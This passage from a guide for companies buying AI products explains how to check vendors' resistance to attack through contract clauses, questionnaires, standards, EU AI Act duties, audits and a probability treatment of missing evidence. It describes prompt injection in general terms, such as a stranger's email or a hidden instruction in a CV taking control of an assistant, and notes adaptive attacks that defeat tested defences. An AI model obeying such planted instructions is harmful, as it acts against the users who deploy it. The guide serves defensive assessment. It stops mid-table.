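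Regular testing can also reveal unannounced changes. The personal blog tianpan.co (2026) advises companies that use a model through an API to lock the model's version in the product's settings and run their own tests every week, with an alert if the results shift. A fixed list of attacks is enough for this purpose. If the number of successful attacks rises from 2 in 100 to 15, for example, the company should call the vendor.

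### Contract terms that make the checks possible

Few contracts seem to provide for any of this. Bloomberg Law's *AI’s Risks Fly Under Contract Drafters’ Radar* (2026) searched more than 670 publicly filed technology agreements signed since the start of 2023 and found that they rarely addressed AI-specific matters. Most companies don't file their contracts publicly, so the sample may not be typical.

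A buyer can start from the wording in two recent documents. The health sector guide has sample clauses that favour the buyer and leave many of the numbers open to negotiation. The GSA clause took effect on 19 October 2026 and applies when the US government buys a system in which a language model is a material feature. A buyer needs five contract terms in particular.

**Notice of model changes.** The guide's sample clause requires 30 days' notice of an update and details of any model changes. It also lets the buyer test the update first, then delay or reject it. The GSA clause requires 30 days' notice before the vendor adds or replaces a model, according to Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026). If the model's developer withdraws a model, the vendor must report this within five business days. A separate seven-day limit applies to changes that weaken safeguards, according to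 FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

The contract also has to define what counts as a change. Most commercial contracts leave "major" and "minor" undefined, which benefits the vendor, according to the blog tianpan.co. A workable definition would cover a new model version, a new source of content for the model, a new tool or permission, and any loosened safeguard. Ideally, the buyer can use both the old and new models for a while and run the same tests on each. A June draft of the GSA clause asked vendors to make reasonable efforts to allow this for 30 days after a major change and 15 days after a minor one, according to the law firm PilieroMazza.

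A right to audit may not include a right to test the product. The guide's sample audit clause lets the buyer inspect the vendor's premises, systems and controls with 30 days' notice, but it doesn't mention attacking the product. The contract should include the permission described in the first step of the test, so that the buyer doesn't have to renegotiate it after every update. The US government has reserved the right to run its own automated assessments of a model and to suspend its use at any time.

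**Test summaries.** The guide calls for the results of security tests, including resistance to adversarial attacks, with every new model version. National Law Review's *Pre-Contract Due Diligence and Operational Safeguards for AI Vendor Engagements* (2026) adds that the tests should match the buyer's use, because a model that passed tests for use as a consumer chatbot may be unsuitable for healthcare decisions. The summary can leave out the attacks themselves.

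**Incident notification.** The guide's sample clause gives the vendor two hours to report critical incidents and 24 hours to report others. The GSA clause allows 72 hours, then requires the vendor to send daily updates and preserve evidence for 90 days. The definition of an incident should include a successful prompt injection even if no data left the product. Otherwise, a vendor might dismiss it as an odd answer and not report it.

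After a serious incident, the guide's sample clause requires proof that the vendor has fixed the flaw. It requires an independent test only if attackers may have got into the vendor's own infrastructure, and a prompt injection can succeed without that. The buyer should therefore add a requirement that the vendor repeat the attack, with variations, on the corrected version and share the results by a fixed date. National Law Review's *Contract Architecture* (2026) suggests a right to end the contract after a data breach. A similar right after a failed retest would give the vendor a strong reason to fix the flaw properly.

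These terms only help if somebody uses them. The law firm Loeb's *AI Contracting* (2026), based on discussions with company lawyers, reports that oversight tends to decline after the parties sign. The buyer should assign one person to read the notices and run the saved tests, and put the dates in that person's calendar.

### What large vendors refuse and what small buyers can do

Large vendors rarely change their terms for one customer. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) describes the contracts of the major model developers as "standardized, non-negotiable" and says these developers don't confirm in writing to individual customers that they meet particular requirements. The coalition represents companies that sell to the US government and was arguing for lighter obligations, but lawyers who negotiate these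 contracts report similar resistance. According to Loeb, vendors increasingly refuse unlimited liability for breaches of confidentiality, which buyers used to get fairly routinely. Shelkey (2026), in *Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts*, writes that vendors are resisting some demands for audit rights and performance guarantees, though their position is slowly shifting where AI is used for critical work. ThoughtRiver's *AI Clauses in Commercial Contracts* (2026), from a company that sells contract software, says that suppliers often see audits as an indirect way to get at their trade secrets.

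A right to reject updates is also hard to obtain for a hosted product, since the vendor would have to keep an old version running for one customer.

Even the US government had to compromise. Under the final GSA clause, a vendor remains responsible when its product uses another company's model, but it only has to make its "best efforts" to vet the subcontractors behind the product. It may also rely partly on existing audits and certificates, much as the coalition had proposed. A small company can hardly expect more, but it can often get some of the same protection in another way:

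| What the vendor refuses | What a small buyer can do instead |
|---|---|
| Personal notice of changes | Subscribe to the release notes and to the model developer's withdrawal notices, and look at the settings every month |
| Permission to attack the product | Ask the vendor to run the buyer's marker documents during a demonstration |
| An audit | Ask to read an existing test summary under a confidentiality agreement |
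| The right to reject updates | Ask for a way to switch off new AI features, and for the right to leave early without a penalty |
| Fixed terms | Attach a copy of the online terms to the contract on the day of signing |
| High or unlimited liability | Keep the most sensitive data out of the product |

Loeb recommends attaching the terms to the contract because vendors can otherwise change them on their own. The contract has to say that the attached copy applies, or the vendor may argue that the newer version on its website has replaced it. Loeb also notes that negotiating success often depends on the size of the deal, the value of the relationship and timing. A small buyer can't do much about the size of the deal, but it can ask before telling the vendor it will buy. It may also do better with an application vendor of its own size than with the developer of the model.

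If the vendor won't change the product or the contract, the article on due diligence in the National Law Review advises the buyer to switch off risky features and set rules for how staff may use the rest. The buyer's administrator can connect the email assistant only to the mailboxes that need it and deny it permission to send messages, both without the vendor's agreement.

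## What questionnaires, standards and audits establish

Vendors that won't show their records or allow a test may instead offer a completed questionnaire, a certificate or an auditor's report. The value of these documents depends on who gave the answers, who checked them and what they were checked against. A vendor can call itself compliant after spending an afternoon filling in a form or months working with outside auditors.

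### The AI Controls Matrix and its questionnaire

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, groups the 247 controls in its AI Controls Matrix into 18 subject areas, according to Bregkou's *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (2026). One area, Model Security, has 13 controls. The AI-CAIQ questionnaire has 320 questions about how a vendor has implemented the controls.

Many of the controls come from the alliance's older list for cloud services and cover matters such as encryption and data centres. Five are especially relevant to threat modelling and resistance to attack. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) give the wording of each control and the checks that an auditor should make at a model developer:

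- AIS-04 requires a secure development process. The auditor looks for a policy on AI-specific threat modelling "or alternative risk mitigation strategies", then takes a sample of models and asks for each one's threat model and proof of adversarial testing before release.
- AIS-05 requires a testing strategy with criteria for accepting new versions. The auditor confirms that the tests include attacks such as evasion, extraction and poisoning, and that the developer dealt with the findings.
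- AIS-09 requires the developer to validate, filter, change or block inputs that show adversarial patterns. The auditor also looks for regular red teaming and for improvements that came out of it.
- MDS-06 requires an assessment of the adversarial threats to each model. It should take account of the model's design, training data and intended use, and rank attacks by feasibility, impact and likelihood.
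- MDS-07 requires model hardening against the attacks identified in that assessment. The auditor asks for test results and for a record that somebody approved any loss of performance.

An auditor who works through all five traces a threat from the analysis to the control and the test, much as a buyer does when checking a threat model. The guidelines also make it harder for a developer to show only its best work, because the auditor compares the developer's list of models with its training logs before choosing a sample. This should reveal any model missing from the list.

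None of the five controls mentions adversarial training. MDS-07 lets the developer choose the technique, which is sensible because the right measure depends on the model and the threats. But a vendor that answers yes to a question about hardening could be using adversarial training or another technique, so a buyer has to ask about adversarial training separately.

The controls also don't set a required test result. Suppose the vendor of the email assistant runs the same 50 saved attacks before each release, blocks them all and keeps good records. One auditor might accept this under AIS-05. Another might object that the guidelines expect testing to keep up with new threats. The alliance leaves such decisions to the auditor's professional judgement. That judgement matters because Nasr and colleagues found that defences that stopped nearly all saved attacks failed against most adaptive ones.

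The answers should also match the vendor's role. The Cloud Security Alliance's version of the guidelines for application vendors, *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026), makes them responsible for controls in their own infrastructure and products. A questionnaire completed by the model's developer therefore doesn't cover the email assistant's detector or its permission to send messages. If an application vendor claims to have hardened a model that it can't retrain, it may be describing the developer's work. Under the guidelines, developers should pass on their threat findings and hardening documentation to companies that build on their models, so the vendor can reasonably ask the developer for both.

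### Self-assessment and audit in STAR for AI

A vendor can publish its answers through STAR for AI, the Cloud Security Alliance's assurance programme, which has a public registry. The alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* describes two levels.

At Level 1, the vendor completes the questionnaire and no outsider audits the answers. The vendor can also submit them to a program called Valid-AI-ted, which scores them automatically and adds a badge to the registry entry. The program assesses the written answers and doesn't attack the product, so a vendor with weak defences might still score well if its answers are well written.

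Level 2 involves an outside auditor. The vendor can extend a certificate for ISO/IEC 27001 or for the AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001, or have accountants include the AI controls in a SOC 2 report. The vendor submits the questionnaire at this level too, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Security, Trust, Assurance & Risk (STAR) Program*.

The requirements for STAR for AI Level 2 have changed. When it opened in November 2025, a vendor needed an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a completed questionnaire and an automatic score, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2* (2025). Outsiders audited the vendor's management of AI, but the vendor answered the detailed security questions itself. The Alliance's guide *STAR for AI Level 2 Certification* (October 2026) requires the auditor responsible for the certificate to make the submission. Anyone relying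 on a Level 2 entry should check its date and how it was submitted, then ask which controls the auditor tested and for which product.

A vendor may truthfully answer yes even when a control is incomplete. Under the 2025 rules, it could do so if the gaps were minor and it described them and gave a plan and a date for closing them. The comments are therefore more informative than the answers. If the email assistant's vendor answers yes on input validation but adds that it will start checking calendar invitations in March, the buyer learns of a weakness and can check in April whether the vendor has fixed it.

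### Ten open questions from Australia

A short list of questions is often better for a first conversation. The Australian guidance on AI supply chains from October 2025 contains ten key questions for organisations that develop or buy AI. Several concern how the vendor knows that nobody has altered its training data, that a saved model is intact, and that the model file contains no hidden malware. Others cover where the data came from, how the vendor would limit the harm if training data leaked, and how it deals with poor security at its own suppliers.

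Only one question is mainly about adversarial examples: "How do you design a model to be resilient to unusual inputs?" The guidance lists adversarial training as a possible measure, but loosely describes it as using an adversarial model to create or augment training data. A vendor that answers that it uses adversarial training should therefore also explain whether the attacks targeted the current version of its model.

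All ten questions start with "how" or "where", so a vendor can't answer them with a yes. But none requires the vendor to show a threat model, and they cover prompt injection only briefly. A buyer of the email assistant would need to add a question on each and check the answers itself, because no outside body does.

### What ETSI requires vendors to test

EN 304 223, the European standard from ETSI that a vendor may claim to follow, was adopted on 8 December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to endorse it and withdraw conflicting standards. Some vendors may still cite an earlier version, TS 104 223, which dates from April 2025.

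Provision 5.1.2-2 requires developers and operators to design and build AI systems that withstand adversarial attacks. ETSI doesn't define how strong an attack the system must withstand or how often it may fail, and no provision mentions adversarial training. The provisions on testing and suppliers are of more practical use because meeting them should produce records:

- 5.2.5-1 requires security testing of every model, application and system that a developer releases.
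- 5.2.5-2 requires the operator to test the system before deployment, with support from the developer. A buyer that operates the email assistant itself can point to this provision if the vendor refuses permission for a test.
- 5.2.5-2.1 recommends independent testers but doesn't require them.
- 5.2.3-3 requires developers and operators to run evaluations again on any released model that they intend to use. An application vendor that has only read the developer's system card hasn't done this.
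- 5.1.2-7 requires a due diligence assessment of any external provider, and recommends making sure that the provider also follows the standard.

The last two give a buyer specific evidence to request from an application vendor. The email assistant's vendor should have results from its own tests of the underlying model and a file assessing the company that developed it. The file might be only a few dated pages comparing two models and explaining the choice, but it should contain more than a link to the developer's website.

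ETSI names a companion document, TS 104 216, as guidance on assessing whether an AI system meets EN 304 223. The standard lists it only as an informative reference, so a vendor can claim to follow the standard without using it. Without any assessment, that claim is only the vendor's own statement. If an assessor used TS 104 216, the buyer should ask which edition it was and whether it was a draft.

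### ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2

ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for how an organisation manages AI. It covers who is responsible, how the organisation assesses risks and decides what to do about them, and how it reviews the results. An accredited body audits the organisation and issues the certificate. The certificate is good evidence that a vendor has a process for managing AI risks, but weak evidence of how a particular product responds to a malicious email.

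Bregkou reports that ISO/IEC 42001 fully covers 145 of the 247 controls in the AI Controls Matrix, partly covers 97 and omits five. The Cloud Security Alliance, which made the comparison, had reason to look for gaps because it promotes its own programme. But a management standard would normally contain less technical detail than the matrix.

The certificate's scope statement names the activities the auditors examined, which may not include the product being sold. The statement of applicability lists the controls the vendor selected and its reasons for excluding others. If the vendor excluded a control on testing, the reason should be listed there.

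In a SOC 2 report, independent accountants assess a service company's controls for security and, if the company chooses, for matters such as availability and privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually of several months. The accountants test only the controls that the vendor describes, so if none of them concerns prompt injection, the vendor can get a clean report even if its AI assistant is highly vulnerable to it.

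A Type 2 report is still worth reading because it describes each test and any exceptions. A buyer can search it for the model, prompt injection and adversarial testing, then see what the accountants did. If they only read the vendor's testing policy, the check was weak. It was much stronger if they sampled releases and found a test log for each, though accountants may not be able to judge how good the logged attacks were.

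Buyers of AI agents may also see a newer certificate, AIUC-1, which covers agents' security, safety and reliability. It leaves general security to ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2, so a vendor also needs one of those. Bregkou found that 104 of the matrix's controls have no counterpart in AIUC-1, which leaves 97 of them to other standards by design. The other seven concern AI and include controls on prompt injection, safe model formats and rehearsing responses to AI incidents.

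### Interview questions for assessors

Security assessors who know ordinary software may overlook threats to AI. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025) is a MITRE framework meant to help them. It matches threats from the ATLAS database with controls from SP 800-53, the catalogue that US federal agencies use. The assessor considers each threat separately for the AI model, its data, the software platform and the surrounding infrastructure, because the same control can require different checks in each.

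SAFE-AI includes more than 30 pages of interview questions with sample answers, which makes it useful to a buyer without an AI specialist, although vendors can read the sample answers too. It dates from April 2025, before ATLAS covered agents well, so an interviewer will have to add questions about the tools that the email assistant can use. It is a method for assessors and doesn't lead to a certificate.

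When Kressel and colleagues were writing, NIST had not adapted its catalogue to AI. In August 2025, NIST proposed to do so with control overlays, which are selections of existing controls adjusted for a particular purpose. It planned separate overlays for uses such as AI assistants, predictive models and agents. A vendor that claims to follow "the NIST overlay" should therefore specify which one and say whether it used a draft or a final text.

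ISO/IEC 27090 gives guidance on security threats to AI systems. It doesn't set requirements, so a vendor may have used it well but can't hold a certificate that proves it.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be resistant to attack. These include tools that filter job applications or evaluate candidates, so the CV-scoring tool would count. An assistant that only helps employees with their email probably would not.

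Article 15(5) requires high-risk systems to be resilient against outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. The provider, the company that puts the system on the market, must take measures that suit the risks. These must include, "where appropriate", ways to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. The article doesn't name prompt injection, but a hidden instruction that changes a candidate's score does alter the system's output.

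The words "where appropriate" leave open which measures a product needs, how well each has to work, and how much cost or lost accuracy would justify leaving one out. The provider makes these decisions first. For recruitment tools, it normally also carries out the conformity assessment without an outside body, although a regulator may later disagree with the result. A declaration of conformity for a CV-scoring tool may therefore rest only on the provider's own assessment.

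Technical standards should eventually narrow the choice. If the European Commission accepts a standard as harmonised, a product that follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The European bodies CEN and CENELEC are responsible for developing the standards that will underpin the Act. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) describes EN 304 223 as positioned to support the Act's cybersecurity provisions, but such support doesn't create the legal presumption.

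The Article 15 duty was due to apply from August 2026, but the 2026 amendments postponed it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. No regulator is enforcing it yet, so a vendor that already claims to comply is describing its preparations, which can be real and worth examining.

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere et al., 2026) provides guiding questions that a buyer can use to examine them. The researchers worked with a bank's software developers and compliance staff to turn Articles 9 to 15 into questions for the provider of a recruitment tool. One of the questions on Article 15 is directly about adversarial training and is more specific than the AI Controls Matrix or the ETSI standard.

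In the case Punzi and colleagues examined, however, the recruitment tool uses another company's language model without further training. The tool's provider is legally responsible for final compliance, but the model's developer may not have supplied the technical information needed to demonstrate it. The provider can still answer with its own tests of the complete tool and the developer's published results. The researchers illustrated their questions with a simplified example and left an empirical evaluation for later, so nobody yet knows how well the questions separate good providers from bad ones.

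Article 13 helps the buyer more directly because it requires the provider to state in the instructions for use the level of robustness and cybersecurity that it tested and that customers can expect. The vendor of a CV-scoring tool will have to write this passage before the duty applies, so a buyer can ask for the draft now.

### Audits of the model developers

An independent audit could reveal whether a model developer runs the training and tests described in its system cards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes such audits for the companies with the most advanced models. Auditors would get secure access to confidential material, including training processes, internal records and staff interviews, and would check the company's safety and security claims against it.

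Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit's findings deserve. At AAL-1, which corresponds to the best current practice, the auditor still relies heavily on what the company provides and mainly assesses a particular system. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more confidential information, depends less on the company's statements and looks at the organisation as a whole. They recommend AAL-1 as the starting point for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

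At AAL-4, the highest level, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the developer. Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is technically and organisationally feasible yet, so any audit available today assumes to some extent that the developer is honest. Some of the proposal's contributors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI systems and might gain from more auditing, but they are frank about these limits.

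They also warn that changes to a model or its surrounding software can make a finding misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to include the conditions under which it holds and to expire when those conditions change.

Governments have begun to promote outside audits. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). The agreement is voluntary, and minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the first auditors may start work before those standards exist. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers starting in 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes this as the first such requirement in any US state.

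An audit of the model's developer helps an application vendor's customers indirectly. A published audit summary could make a system card more believable if the auditor examined prompt injection and not only risks such as model theft or help with cyberattacks. But customers would learn nothing from it about the vendor's own work. The developer of the email assistant's model could do very well in an audit even if the assistant's program still pastes strangers' emails into the part of the request reserved for the employee.

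### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Who answers | Who checks | What it covers on threats and attacks | What a pass leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-CAIQ at STAR for AI Level 1 | Vendor | No outside auditor; scoring software if the vendor chooses | Threat analysis, attack tests, input validation, hardening | That the answers are true |
| STAR for AI Level 2 | Vendor | Outside auditor, but in the first version only for ISO/IEC 42001 | The same controls | That the product resists strong attacks |
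| Australian questions | Vendor | Buyer | Tampering, malware and unusual inputs; no question on the threat model | Any answer that the buyer doesn't follow up |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Vendor | Nobody, unless the vendor arranges an assessment | Threat analysis and security tests | That the tests were hard and the results good |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Vendor | Accredited certification body | The process for managing AI risks | That a particular product is secure |
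| SOC 2 | Vendor | Independent accountants | Only the controls that the vendor describes | Protection against any threat without a control |
| SAFE-AI | Vendor's staff, in interviews | Buyer's assessor | AI threats from ATLAS, matched with NIST's controls | That the product works as the staff describe (there is no formal pass) |
| EU AI Act, Article 15(5) | Provider | For recruitment tools, usually the provider; regulators may intervene | Poisoning, adversarial examples and other attacks, "where appropriate" | That the omitted measures were unnecessary |
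| Frontier AI audit | Model developer | Independent auditors | The developer's safety and security claims | That the application vendor's product is secure |

### Is a common questionnaire worth using?

One criticism of all these instruments is that their requirements are easier to write than to verify. Besides the missing audit protocols, the experts Gekker and colleagues consulted wanted specifications for demanding red teaming, which they ranked second among the most cost-effective priorities in AI security. The AI Controls Matrix and the ETSI standard require vendors to test for attacks, but auditors do not yet have an agreed way to decide whether a test was hard enough, so two honest auditors could reach different conclusions about the 50 saved attacks.

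This is a good reason not to treat a pass as proof of resistance, but a common questionnaire has other uses that don't require a perfect method of verification. A vendor with 200 customers can answer one set of questions carefully instead of 200 different sets in a hurry. Customers can compare vendors' answers to the same question, or one vendor's answers from year to year. A small company also gets questions it might not have known to ask, such as whether the vendor verifies a model file after each transfer.

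The main danger is the questionnaire's size. Without an audit, a file with 320 answers contains only the vendor's own statements, though it looks like a great deal of evidence. Reading them all may also use up the time the buyer had set aside for checking.

It therefore makes sense to accept the common questionnaire, skim most of it, and ask for one working record behind each of the five answers on threats and attacks. For the email assistant, these could be:

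- for AIS-04, the revision history of the threat model;
- for AIS-05, the attack-test log for the latest release;
- for AIS-09, a week of entries from the log of blocked inputs;
- for MDS-06, the latest change to the threat assessment, with the reason for it;
- for MDS-07, test results with and without one of the hardening measures.

An application vendor may have to get part of the last two from the model's developer. A vendor that has had a Level 2 audit can supply the auditor's description of the tests for these controls, and the buyer can choose one or two records to inspect itself. If the records exist, finding them should take the vendor's engineers an hour or two, far less than answering another long questionnaire would.

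## Which absences are warning signs

In most assessments something is missing, such as a document the vendor never wrote, a test it never ran or an answer nobody could give. A gap counts against a vendor only to the extent that sound vendors would rarely have it. Advice to buyers often treats every gap as a red flag. For example, ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, lists a vendor's inability to explain clearly how its model was trained. But a careful vendor whose application uses another company's model may be unable to explain this because the model's developer has never published it.

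### How much a missing item should count

A vendor is sound, here, if it does the security work its product needs, and weak if it doesn't. Suppose a buyer thinks a vendor is equally likely to be either. The buyer can picture 100 of each. All the numbers in this example are invented.

If 10 of the sound vendors and 70 of the weak ones lack a certain item, 80 vendors lack it and only 10 of those are sound. Learning that the item is missing therefore lowers the chance that the vendor is sound from 50% to 12.5%. If 60 of the sound vendors and 70 of the weak ones lack the item, 60 of the 130 vendors without it are sound, and the chance falls only to about 46%. In general:

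$$P(\text{sound} \mid \text{missing}) = \frac{p\,s}{p\,s + (1-p)\,w}$$

Here *p* is the chance that the vendor is sound before the buyer looks, *s* is the share of sound vendors that lack the item, and *w* is the share of weak vendors that lack it. The same method gives the chance when the vendor does have the item:

| Sound vendors that lack it | Weak vendors that lack it | Chance of soundness if missing | Chance of soundness if present |
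|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70% | 12.5% | 75% |
| 60% | 70% | 46% | 57% |

Weak vendors lack both items equally often, so the two absences differ as warning signs only because sound vendors lack one more often than the other. A buyer who asks only whether a weak vendor would lack an item will give too much weight to a missing certificate and to many other absences.

The buyer's earlier confidence matters too. If good test logs and a convincing demonstration have made the buyer 90% confident, the first item's absence lowers that to 56%. This is a good reason to ask more questions, but not to reject the vendor.

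Several absences are much stronger evidence than one if they are unrelated, but not if they share a cause. Suppose half of vendors are sound, and two items are each missing at 10% of sound vendors and 70% of weak ones. If the absences are independent within each group, a vendor that lacks both items has a 2% chance of being sound. But a vendor without a threat model can't have a revision history for it either, so the second absence adds no information and the chance stays at the 12.5% implied by the first. A long list of gaps may have a single cause, which the buyer should count once.

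### What AI vendors usually lack

Nobody seems to have measured these shares separately for sound and weak vendors, but two surveys give overall figures. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected public information on 30 widely used AI agents. It found no internal safety results for 25 of them and no information on outside testing for 23.

Published results are missing for 25 of the 30 agents, so their absence can't be a strong warning sign unless most vendors are weak. If 15 of the agents came from sound vendors, at least 10 of those 15 would have no published results. The absence would then lower the chance that a vendor is sound by at most 10 percentage points, from 50% to 40%. If only five agents came from sound vendors, they could be the same five that have published results, in which case every agent without them would come from an unsound vendor.

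How surprising an absence is also depends on the type of vendor. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for the vulnerability reporting channels of 264 AI vendors and found none for 36% of them. Only 8% of companies that provide models lacked a channel, compared with 68% of those that sell data science platforms, so a missing channel is more surprising at a model developer.

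Both surveys relied mostly on public material, and a buyer can ask for more. Staufer and colleagues recorded "none found" when they found no public information, "none" when they had confirmed an absence, and "not applicable" when the question didn't fit the product. A buyer's notes should make the same distinctions, and add "withheld" for items the vendor has but won't show. Only confirmed absences belong in the calculation above. A vendor's failure to reply is also a weaker warning sign when the person asking isn't a customer. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries, and only 23% replied. It is less normal for a vendor to ignore a paying customer's question for that long.

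### Eleven absences and their weights

The weights in this table are judgements about how often sound vendors would lack each item. A "strong" weight means the absence should change the buyer's decision unless the vendor answers the follow-up question well.

| What is missing | Most likely innocent explanation | Follow-up question | Model developer | Application vendor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dated threat model for the product | The analysis is in tickets and design notes | Can an engineer draw the data flows and show where you chose each control? | Strong | Strong |
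| The name and version of the underlying model | The salesperson doesn't know, or the product switches between models | Which models could handle our data today? | Strong | Strong |
| Any answer beyond a general security certificate | Sales staff sent the standard package | Which test in the audit report covers prompt injection? | Strong | Strong |
| Any admitted remaining risk (the vendor claims complete immunity) | The marketing department wrote the claim | Will an engineer put it in writing and show the tests? | Strong | Strong |
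| A retest after the last model change | The change was this week | When will you run it, and can we keep the old version until then? | Strong | Strong |
| A way to report a prompt injection | The general support address accepts such reports | Who would handle one, and what happened to the last? | Strong | Strong if customers have no contact either; otherwise moderate |
| Any recorded finding, ever | The product is new, or an outside tester keeps the records | How many attacks did you try, and which came closest? | Strong | Strong |
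| Adversarial training | The vendor can't retrain the model | What limits the damage if an attack succeeds? | Moderate to strong, unless outsiders can't influence the inputs | Weak |
| The text of the test attacks | It would help attackers | Can we see the types, dates and results, and watch one test? | Weak | Weak |
| A security certificate | The company is young | Can we see the working records instead? | Weak if young, moderate if established | Weak if young, moderate if established |
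| A test result of 0% | The testers attacked hard | Which attacks worked, and what could they have done? | Weak | Weak |

Each strong warning sign is the absence of something a sound vendor can easily supply. For example, an engineer can look up the name and version of the model in a minute. Some products use several models. Staufer and colleagues found that nine of the 30 agents let customers choose between developers, and that HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build their own agents, picks a model automatically. But Breeze uses only OpenAI's models, so HubSpot could still provide a short list. A vendor that can't produce such a list doesn't know whose test results apply to its product, or which other company processes the buyer's data.

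A missing dated threat model deserves a little more tolerance, because some good engineers write very little down. If the email assistant's engineer can draw the data flows from memory and open an old ticket explaining why the program holds outgoing messages for approval, the vendor has done the analysis and can write it up in a day or two. If the engineer has to work out during the meeting where a stranger's text enters the program, the vendor has not done the analysis.

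It is normal for a vendor to send a compliance certificate first, but sending it again in reply to a specific question about prompt injection is a warning sign. HubSpot, for instance, lists SOC 2 and other compliance certifications for Breeze and had an outside firm carry out a penetration test, but Staufer and colleagues found neither the test's method nor its results. They describe this focus on compliance as typical of business platforms, so a buyer learns little about HubSpot in particular from it.

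Claims of complete immunity contradict what the largest developers write about their own products. Piao and colleagues report that Google rejected reports of jailbreaks partly because it may be impossible to prevent them fully, and that OpenAI excluded some problems because it couldn't fix them directly. Regulators may also object to such claims. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, alleged that the face recognition company IntelliVision didn't have adequate support for its claim that a photo or video couldn't fool its system. According to Bloomberg Government's *FTC Order Prohibits Facial Recognition Tech’s Unbacked Claims* (2024), the proposed settlement prohibited misleading statements about the system's ability to recognise a live person. It also required "competent and reliable testing" behind any claim that the system was free of bias. A buyer can ask for the same kind of testing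 behind a claim of immunity.

Failing to retest after a model change is hard to excuse because the vendor should already have the tests, and the old results describe a product customers no longer use. The model developer's tests of the new version help, but they don't cover an application vendor's instructions, tools and detector.

The buyer should check which kinds of problem the vendor's reporting channel accepts. Among the policies that Piao and colleagues examined, 10 accepted reports of prompt injection and four excluded them, while three accepted reports of jailbreaks and eight excluded them. A vendor that excludes jailbreak reports is following common practice. A vendor that gives customers no way to report prompt injection, such as a stranger's email taking control of their assistant, will learn of the problem late, perhaps from the news.

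A record with no findings is suspicious, given that participants in the contest run by Dziemian and colleagues beat all 13 models. If an honest test of each new release had a 50% chance of finding something (an invented figure), the chance of finding nothing in ten releases would be 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. More likely, the vendor didn't test, tested very gently or didn't write down the results. An empty record could be innocent, though, for a product with one release and no access to outside text.

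Good vendors often lack the items marked as weak signs. Keeping attack texts private protects a vendor's customers and stops other developers from training on the texts, which would make the test easier to pass. A young company may not have existed long enough to have some documents. For example, a company that launched in the spring is unlikely to have a SOC 2 Type 2 report by summer.

### Why publishing a weakness is usually a good sign

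It is usually a mistake to prefer a vendor that has published no attack success rate over one that has published a rate above zero. To publish this figure, a vendor has to run attacks, count the successes and accept some embarrassment. Weak vendors rarely have the figure, and those that do have little reason to release it.

Publishing an attack success rate above zero can be strong evidence that a vendor is sound, even though not publishing one is only weak evidence that it isn't. Suppose 20 of 100 sound vendors publish such a rate and two of 100 weak vendors do (these numbers are again invented). A vendor that publishes then has a 91% chance of being sound. A vendor that doesn't still has a 45% chance, because most sound vendors don't publish either.

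The attack success rate matters even when the vendor deserves credit for publishing it. If attacks succeed in half the scenarios with all safeguards on, the buyer should limit what the product can do. Vendors risk nothing by publishing a low rate from an easy static test, so a breakdown that includes the attacks that worked is more convincing.

Public incidents call for similar caution. Staufer and colleagues found known incidents or reported security concerns for eight of the 30 agents. These included products from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, whose safety reporting they found the most thorough. Anthropic's Claude Code, the only agent with information in all eight of their safety categories, was among them. Popular products attract more researchers, and companies that invite reports receive more of them. A rival with no known incidents may be safer, or it may not have been examined.

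### Why a total score can hide a fatal gap

After collecting the answers, many buyers will want to turn them into a score. Huang, Halak and Kang (2026), in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, provide a scale for 62 controls, from 0 for the weakest to 3 for the strongest. Five of the controls are useful examples:

| Control | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
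| Threat modelling | None | Ad hoc | Documented | Maintained and reviewed |
| Reporting of vulnerabilities | None | Policy only | Staff take in reports | Staff rank reports and meet promised response times |
| Filtering of harmful input | None | Manual rules | Mixed or limited | Continuous and verified |
| Repeating of evaluations | None | Ad hoc | Scheduled | Automated at regular intervals |
| Checks on suppliers | None | Questionnaires | Tracked | Regular new reviews |

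The scale gives higher scores for evidence of continuing work than for paperwork. A reporting policy with nobody assigned to run it scores only 1, as does a buyer or vendor that checks its own suppliers only with questionnaires.

Adding up such scores causes trouble, as an invented comparison of two email assistants shows:

| Control | Vendor A | Vendor B |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | 3 | 2 |
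| Attack tests | 3 | 2 |
| Detector | 3 | 2 |
| Reporting of vulnerabilities | 3 | 2 |
| Approval before sending email | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 12 | 10 |

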